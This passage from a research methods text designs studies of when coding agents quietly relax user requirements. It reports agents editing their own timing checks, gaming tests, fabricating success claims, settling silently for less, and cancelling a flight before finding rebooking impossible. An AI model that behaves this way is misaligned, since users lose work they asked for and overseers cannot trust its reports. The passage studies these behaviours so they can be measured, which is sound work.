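If every mistake had an independent 30% chance of repair in each round, 94% would be repaired after eight rounds. The observed figure was much lower, which suggests that some mistakes were nearly impossible for these agents to find from the bare message. Giving up after about four rounds could therefore be sensible, as it was for the optimizer that learns from failure. Telling the agents once which tests had failed achieved about as much as three rounds of the bare message, so an agent that gives up after the fourth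 bare message might have succeeded with better information.

The researchers counted repairs but didn't record what the agents were aiming for in each round. In the later rounds, an agent might have kept the full request as its target, worked on an easier version, or handed in the same code again. The theory makes different predictions about these cases, so the published transcripts could be useful for telling them apart.

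Cuadron and Gupta also sent the message at random to agents whose work was correct. In about 98% of these false alarms, the work still passed after the repair round. A single report of failure therefore rarely led GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to give up anything the tests covered. This fits the prediction that agents relax their aspirations only after several failures, though agents that never relax them would produce the same result.

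### Requests that can't be met

In at least four of the six coding studies, everything the agents were supposed to deliver was feasible. Zeng and colleagues had a reference solution for every request, and the original program that Ma and colleagues used passed all 222 tests. In the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Cuadron and Gupta, code from the projects' own histories passed the hidden tests. Any agent that relaxed its goals in these four studies therefore gave up a feasible level, which the theory can explain only as a mistaken judgment after too few attempts.

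*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes requests that an agent shouldn't carry out as given, though not in coding. It has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated office, travel and similar systems. One task in each pair is possible, and the other has a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as conflicting instructions, a missing tool or a tool that fails during the work. The correct response to the changed task is to refuse or ask the user for clarification.

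The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models did so in fewer than half. An agent that always acts or always refuses would score zero, and one that decides at random would score at most 25%. An agent can score low by refusing possible tasks as well as by acting on impossible ones, so the score doesn't show how often agents quietly settled for less than the user wanted.

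Some agents took a harmful step before finding out that they couldn't complete the task. In one case, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancelled the flight, found no suitable replacement, and then reported that the rebooking had failed. It had met one of the two requirements but could no longer restore the original booking. Selten's decision maker, by contrast, adjusts all its targets before carrying out a plan. A coding agent can usually undo an edit, but it faces the same risk if it deletes data or publishes a release before checking whether the rest of the request is possible.

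## How to test the predictions on transcripts

Researchers could test these predictions by giving coding agents tasks with several requirements, measuring every patch against all of them, and recording when the agents start to accept less. No study has done all of this, but published studies of transcripts have tried several parts.

### Fix the requirements and scales first

Suppose the invoice export has two requirements in addition to its original four. It may use at most 200 megabytes of memory, and it may not add outside packages to the project. Before reading any transcript, the group lists all six requirements, keeping the scales for the original four and giving each new one a scale. The memory limit can rise to 400 or 800 megabytes, and the limit on new outside packages can rise from zero to one or two.

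The group can take the scales from separate pilot runs and keep them for the main study even if they fit badly. That way, it can't later explain away a large concession by changing them.

The group also needs its own hidden check for each requirement and a saved copy of the code after every patch, because a project's tests can miss a requirement completely. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports 170 patches that passed functional checks but left or created a security flaw. In one case, the agent had to repair code that built a system command from outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests still passed because they used only harmless inputs.

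### Mark failures, progress and relaxations

The unit of analysis is the stretch between one patch and the next, as in the study by Hu and colleagues. Only the last run of each test in a stretch counts, so rerunning a test doesn't add a failure.

For each patch, the group records what its hidden checks measured and, separately, what the agent saw. The two can differ for many steps. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks and found that the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. An agent can't lower a target in response to a failure it hasn't seen, so the group counts a patch as a failure only once some output shows the agent that the patch falls short.

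A patch makes partial progress if it comes closer to an unmet requirement than any earlier patch and doesn't fall further behind on another requirement. If four successive patches give export times of 19, 14, 12 and 13 seconds, all still too slow, the second and third make partial progress, but the fourth doesn't because it is slower than the third.

Raters mark a relaxation if the agent had been trying to meet a requirement, saw that it was falling short, and then treated a lower value as enough. Three kinds of evidence bear on the last condition:

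| Evidence | Example | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent edits | It changes the limit in its own timing check from 2 seconds to 5 | A temporary change while it looks for a bug |
| What it accepts as done | It sees 12 seconds, moves on to the documentation and never returns to speed | It has lost track of the limit |
| What it reports | It writes that the export is complete and takes 12 seconds | It mentions the time without knowing that it breaks the limit |

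One kind of evidence is seldom enough to show that an agent has relaxed its target, so the group could require two kinds and date the relaxation to whichever appears first. If the agent later returns to the original target, raters mark both the relaxation and the restoration.

Raters should read one patch at a time without knowing how the run ends. If they know it ends with no PDF export, every earlier doubt about the PDF looks like the moment the agent gave it up. Judging a run without its ending is harder, though. Zhao and colleagues had a model read only the beginning of a run and judge whether the run was already beyond recovery. It caught 18.2% of such cases when it knew only the task's name and 28.8% when it also had the core requirements. For errors where the agent had ignored a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. Raters therefore need the list of requirements. They could also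 read each transcript a second time with the ending known, and the group could report when the agent appeared to give up a goal in each reading.

Raters should also record why the agent didn't meet each unmet requirement. The judge prompt in *ANCHOR* (2026) distinguishes whether the agent didn't notice a constraint, misunderstood it, understood it but chose to violate it for another goal, or tried to comply but lacked the ability. Only a violation the agent chose can be a relaxation.

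### Why the agent's own explanation isn't enough

Searching the agent's messages for phrases such as "good enough" would be much easier, but it would miss most concessions, judging by *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). The paper studies cases where an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement and then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. In one task, an agent had to fill in failed fields while preserving the fields that were already correct. It chose a design that could overwrite the correct ones, and called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable".

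Just before the agents wrote any code, Wang and Zhang asked them where they had decided to handle a requirement differently from what the task stated. GPT-5.6-Luna's answers contained 90 such cases in 61 of 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's contained 227 in 105 tasks.

| Reason the agent gave | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement can mean something else | 36 | 77 |
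| Some situations it covers won't arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |

The agent openly lowered its standard in only 21% of cases with the first model and 14% with the second. In the largest group of cases for GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent believed, or at least wrote, that it was still meeting the requirement.

How researchers ask an agent about its choices also seems to matter. Wang and Zhang asked the agent to act as an adviser helping to revise the task description, then had it check each choice it reported against the original task. This raised the share of tasks solved from 43.4% to 49.6% in the first run. When they asked directly, without the adviser role, the share was 43.4% again. They take this to mean that an agent asked directly has nothing to report about a choice it has already accepted, but for this version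 they give the number of tasks solved, not the number of choices reported.

The higher success rate shows that asking can also change what the agent does next, so a group that wants to ask should do so in a copy of the conversation and let the original run continue. The answers still wouldn't show whether the finished code meets the requirement, so they can support the evidence from edits and hidden checks but not replace it.

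### Check that raters agree

At least two people should label a sample independently. If a judge model labels the remaining transcripts, the group should compare it with those people. Raw agreement is misleading when relaxations are rare, so studies usually report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each mark 5 of 100 stretches as relaxations but never the same ones. They agree on 90% of the stretches, yet kappa is −0.05. If they share three of the five, agreement rises only to 96%, but kappa rises to 0.58. This happens in practice too. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a judge model reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on violations that involved reading files, but about zero on two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred.

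The sample should therefore contain more relaxations than a random draw would. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes a sample chosen so that both values of every label appeared. Four experts labelled it without knowing the model, the score or the judge model's label. The judge model's kappa with the experts' majority vote ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across four labels.

Labellers tend to agree less when a label needs more interpretation. Zeng and colleagues had a judge model sort agents' final reports into four kinds, without giving it the name of the agent's model or the test results. A second, independent labelling of 209 reports matched the first with a kappa of 0.90, but the labels cover only what a report states. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a judge model and human annotators looked for 17 kinds of error in whole transcripts. They agreed on 88% of decisions, but kappa was only 0.54, which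 implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement.

Relaxations need at least as much interpretation, especially when an agent partly meets a requirement. Two members of Bai's team independently classified 35 suspected security failures as real, partial or false alarms. They agreed on 19 of the 24 cases that either called real, but on only 3 of the 7 that either called partial. A pilot round can settle many such cases. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports an initial kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases. After calibration, agreement between a human and a model on the name of the failure was above 0.7.

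Two raters can also agree for the wrong reason. Zhao and colleagues' annotators reached kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, but both started from a draft written by the same model. Raters should finish their own labels before they see any others. Wang and Zhang used two models as annotators, and one of the researchers checked only the cases where the models disagreed, so nobody would have caught a mistake that both models made. Researchers should also check a random sample of the cases where the raters agree.

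A few dozen stretches are too few for this, and several hundred would be more sensible. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.46 for severity ratings of 18 defects, with an interval from 0.01 (about chance) to 0.81 (near-perfect agreement).

### Timing: the hazard of relaxation

The hazard of relaxation is the chance that an agent relaxes a requirement after a failed patch, given that it hasn't relaxed any before. If 100 runs fail on their first patch and 10 agents then relax a requirement, the hazard after one failure is 10%. If 80 of the remaining 90 runs fail again and 16 agents relax one, the hazard after two failures is 20%. Runs that succeed or reach their limit leave the calculation at that point, but their earlier failures still count.

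A simple logistic model relates the hazard *h* to three quantities:

log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*F* + *b*₂*B* + *b*₃*U*.

*F* is the number of failures since the agent last made progress, *B* is the share of its budget used, and *U* is the number of alternatives it hasn't tried. The group should list the workable alternatives for each task beforehand, since some agents write down more of their ideas than others.

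If the coefficients are −3, 0.6, 1 and −0.5, an agent with one failure, 10% of its budget used and two untried alternatives has a hazard of about 4%. After four failures without progress, with 40% of the budget used and no untried alternatives, the hazard is 45%. If agents relax a target because they judge it unreachable, *b*₁ should be positive and *b*₃ negative. If they treat effort as a firm goal, *b*₂ should be positive. An agent that always relaxes its target after exactly three failures would have a hazard that jumps from zero to one. The model would smooth over this jump, so the group should also estimate the hazard separately for each number of failures.

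The hazard before any failure should be estimated separately. Wang and Zhang's agents had not written any code when they reported their 90 and 227 concessions, so failed patches can't have caused them. Strictly, a choice made while planning isn't a relaxation, because the agent hasn't tried to meet the requirement. But if most concessions happen at this stage, aspiration adaptation explains only a small part of why agents deliver less than the user asked for.

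### Easy and hard tasks

Mixing tasks of different difficulty can produce a rising hazard even when accumulated failures have no effect on any agent. Suppose there are 400 runs of easy tasks and 100 runs of hard ones. On easy tasks, each patch has a 70% chance of success, and 5% of agents relax after each failure. On hard tasks, every patch fails, and 30% of agents relax after each failure.

| Failure number | Easy runs | Hard runs | Agents that relax | Combined hazard |
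|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 36 | 16% |
| 2 | 34 | 70 | 23 | 22% |
| 3 | 10 | 49 | 15 | 26% |

The combined hazard rises from 16% to 26% because the easy runs succeed and drop out, leaving mostly hard ones. Combining tasks can also bias the hazard downward. With equal numbers of two kinds of unsolvable task, and constant hazards of 10% and 40%, the combined hazard falls from 25% to 22% to 19% because the agents that relax readily drop out first.

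This kind of error has already affected research on coding agents. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Agents take more steps on harder tasks and fail them more often, which had made long runs look like a cause or sign of failure. The second comparison also has a weakness, because it compares different agents.

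Repeated runs from the same saved point avoid both problems. The group saves the project files and the whole conversation just after a patch, then restarts the agent from there many times. Every copy has the same task, agent and history, so the share of copies that relax before the next patch estimates the hazard at that point. If the true hazard is 20%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 20 copies and 4 with 100.

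The group can also run an experiment on the copies. Suppose the best export time so far is 12 seconds. The group runs the next patch on a slower machine for half of the copies and on a faster one for the rest, so each agent sees a true measurement of either 12 seconds or 6. If agents relax their targets equally often in both halves, partial progress doesn't delay relaxation.

Copies from one saved point share everything that happened before it, so 100 copies provide precise evidence about one situation and very little about others. Running 20 copies on each of 40 tasks would be more informative than running 100 copies on each of 8 tasks.

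### Order: predict the other half of the tasks

To test whether an agent has a stable retreat order, researchers estimate the order from half of the tasks and use it to predict the agent's choices on the other half. In each task, two requirements should conflict, such as speed and format support, and the agent should be able to relax either one. Variants of the same program must stay in the same half, because otherwise a prediction could be correct only because the agent treats nearly identical tasks alike.

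Suppose there are 40 tasks. In the first 20, the agent usually gives up speed before formats, formats before memory, and memory before the ban on new packages. For each of the other 20, the group uses this order to predict which of the two conflicting requirements the agent will give up first, and writes the prediction down before reading the transcript. Guessing would get about 10 of the 20 right, and 15 or more right only 2% of the time.

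An agent could also get a good score by simply lowering whichever target its last patch missed. Two versions of the starting program can distinguish this from a stable order. One already exports all three formats but takes 12 seconds, so early patches tend to miss the time limit. The other is fast but exports only two formats, so early patches tend to miss the third format. An agent with a stable order gives up speed in both versions, while an agent that lowers the missed target gives up speed in the first and a format in the second.

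The retreat variable may change after the first relaxation, so the group should score first and second relaxations separately. It will probably have far fewer second relaxations to score.

### Extent: count what chance would allow

Selten's success measure also works for agents. It is the hit rate minus the share of possible moves that a prediction allows. An agent with six requirements can relax any combination of one or more, which gives 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible sets. The prediction that agents relax exactly one requirement allows six of these sets, a share of 6/63, or about 0.095. If agents relax exactly one in 80% of cases, the prediction scores 0.80 − 0.095 = 0.705.

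The group can make the prediction stricter by also requiring the target to fall by only one step. The scales chosen earlier have 4 values each for formats, time and tests, 3 each for memory and packages, and 2 for the test files. These give 1,151 ways to lower at least one target, and only 6 of them lower a single target by a single step, so the chance share drops to 0.005.

An agent without any procedure could score close to 0.705. Suppose that an agent drops each of the six requirements independently with a probability of 10%. When it drops any, it drops exactly one 76% of the time, and the prediction scores 0.66. The group should therefore also estimate how often the agent drops each requirement, calculate how often it would drop exactly one if it dropped them independently, and compare the hit rate with that figure.

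Selten calculated an overall score by averaging the results for his three predictions, weighted by the number of adjustments behind each. If an agent often lowers its targets but rarely gets the chance to raise them, the overall score would mostly reflect how it lowers them. Reporting the three scores separately as well would show whether the agent ever tries to restore a target.

### Five manipulations

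The group can learn more by changing the task than by observing it, if it assigns the changes at random. Suppose each export needs a new approval from an outside service. The group runs the service and controls how long it takes to reply, but keeps the two-second limit fixed. The expectations in the table follow from the accounts compared earlier, and no study has tested them.

| Change | Aspiration adaptation | Optimizer | Agent that games its tests | Agent that has lost track |
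|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service takes four seconds, so the limit is impossible | lowers one target by a step after several failures | gives up sooner if the cause is plain | looks for a way to pass the timing test without the approval | works only on what it still has in view |
| The user says which requirement matters most | may change its retreat order, but makes no trade once it has stopped | gives up whatever matters least, even late in the run | no change | returns to a requirement once the user mentions it |
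| The user allows 40 patches instead of 12 | no change with a fixed failure count, later if effort is a firm goal | continues while a patch is worth its cost | no change | no change |
| The service becomes fast midway | Selten: returns to two seconds if it learns of the change; Simon: keeps a satisfactory version | returns if it learns of the change and the gain is worth the work | no change once the tests pass | no change |
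| The agent can ask the user and get an instant answer | may ask after the number of failures that used to precede a relaxation | asks when the answer is worth more than the interruption | seldom asks | doesn't ask about the missing requirement |

Impossible requirements are useful because, as *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out, an agent that reports success on an impossible task must have taken an unintended shortcut. Here, for example, it might reuse an old approval.

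The group has to be sure that the task is impossible. *SpecGuard* (2026) offers a formal method for tasks whose description and tests contradict each other. A model translates each into logical constraints, and a computer-checked proof establishes that no program can satisfy both sets. The proof applies to the task only if the translation is accurate. The method covers only the values that a program takes in and returns, so it wouldn't cover a time limit. Using a service with a known delay is a simpler way to ensure that a time limit can't be met.

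For these tasks, raters can use the four labels in *AgentHabit* (2026), which distinguish agents that explain that the request can't be met, explain this and offer an alternative, silently deliver something else, or pretend to have met the request. Pretending will probably be common. Zhao and colleagues found that agents claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs, and that 84% of these fabrications began once the run was beyond recovery. An agent that invents a time of 1.8 seconds has probably stopped trying to reach it, so raters should look for the relaxation in its earlier edits.

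A statement about importance should come at the beginning of some runs and after the agent has stopped improving its code in others, because aspiration adaptation and optimization differ mainly in the second case. For the fourth change, the group needs one version with a notice that the service is now faster and one without. The notice shouldn't mention the two-second limit, because that would also remind an agent that had lost track of the limit. Without a notice, even an agent that follows Selten's procedure may not return to two seconds, because it remembers that this target failed.

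### Results that would count against aspiration adaptation

The group should write down in advance which results it would accept as a refutation. The timing prediction could count as refuted if the hazard doesn't rise with failures in runs restarted from saved points, or if it is the same with and without progress. The order prediction could count as refuted if it does no better than guessing on the second half of the tasks. The extent prediction could count as refuted if agents relax a single target no more often than they would by dropping targets independently, or if they frequently jump over values they hadn't tried. A failure to restore targets would count only against Selten's procedure.

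If a single prediction failed, part of the theory would still hold. For instance, if an agent lowered one target at a time in no stable order, the theory would describe its steps but couldn't predict what the user would lose.

### Threats to validity

Leaving out unfinished runs would distort the hazard of relaxation. Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 of 5,040 possible runs because they ended abnormally or never finished, mostly due to technical problems. That was reasonable for studying complete runs. In a study of relaxation, however, a run that reaches its limit may be one where the agent kept every requirement, and excluding it would make agents look more likely to relax requirements than they are.

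Agents built on the same language model are also not independent evidence. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that used the same model, either Claude 4 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4.5, but had different surrounding programs succeeded or failed together on 85% to 93% of tasks. A group that tests one model in five surrounding programs therefore learns mostly about that model.

Behaviour also varies between runs of the same agent on the same task. Hu and colleagues ran their baseline agents three times to measure this variation, and still considered counts of particular behaviours too noisy to support their main conclusions. Counts of relaxations are probably at least as noisy, which is another reason to use many restarts.

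Artificial conflicts may not resemble ordinary work. An agent might recognize a service with an exact four-second delay as part of a test and behave more carefully than usual. The group could check this by applying the same labels to transcripts from real projects. It couldn't confirm that a requirement in those projects is impossible, but it could see whether agents relax requirements in the same order.

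### Accounts that would remain hard to separate

As long as the task stays the same, an optimizer that learns from failure and makes small concessions can look the same as an aspiration adapter. The manipulations help tell them apart only if the group decides beforehand roughly how much the agent gains from success and loses by continuing.

Transcripts can't distinguish Simon's decision maker from Selten's when the first satisfactory version can't be improved, or when the agent has no patches left to try. An agent that games its tests also looks like an aspiration adapter whose retreat variable is a requirement the tests don't cover, if both relax that requirement after a few failures. Adding a test for the requirement wouldn't separate them, because the adapter might also find it harder to relax once it's tested. Restarting from a point before the first failure would help, because the test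 gamer should often skip the requirement even when nothing has failed yet.

An agent that silently relaxed a requirement can produce the same transcript, up to the final report, as an agent that lost track of it. Reminding the agent of the requirement distinguishes the two only if the agent that relaxed it ignores the reminder. An agent trained to follow instructions might instead resume work on a requirement it had knowingly given up.
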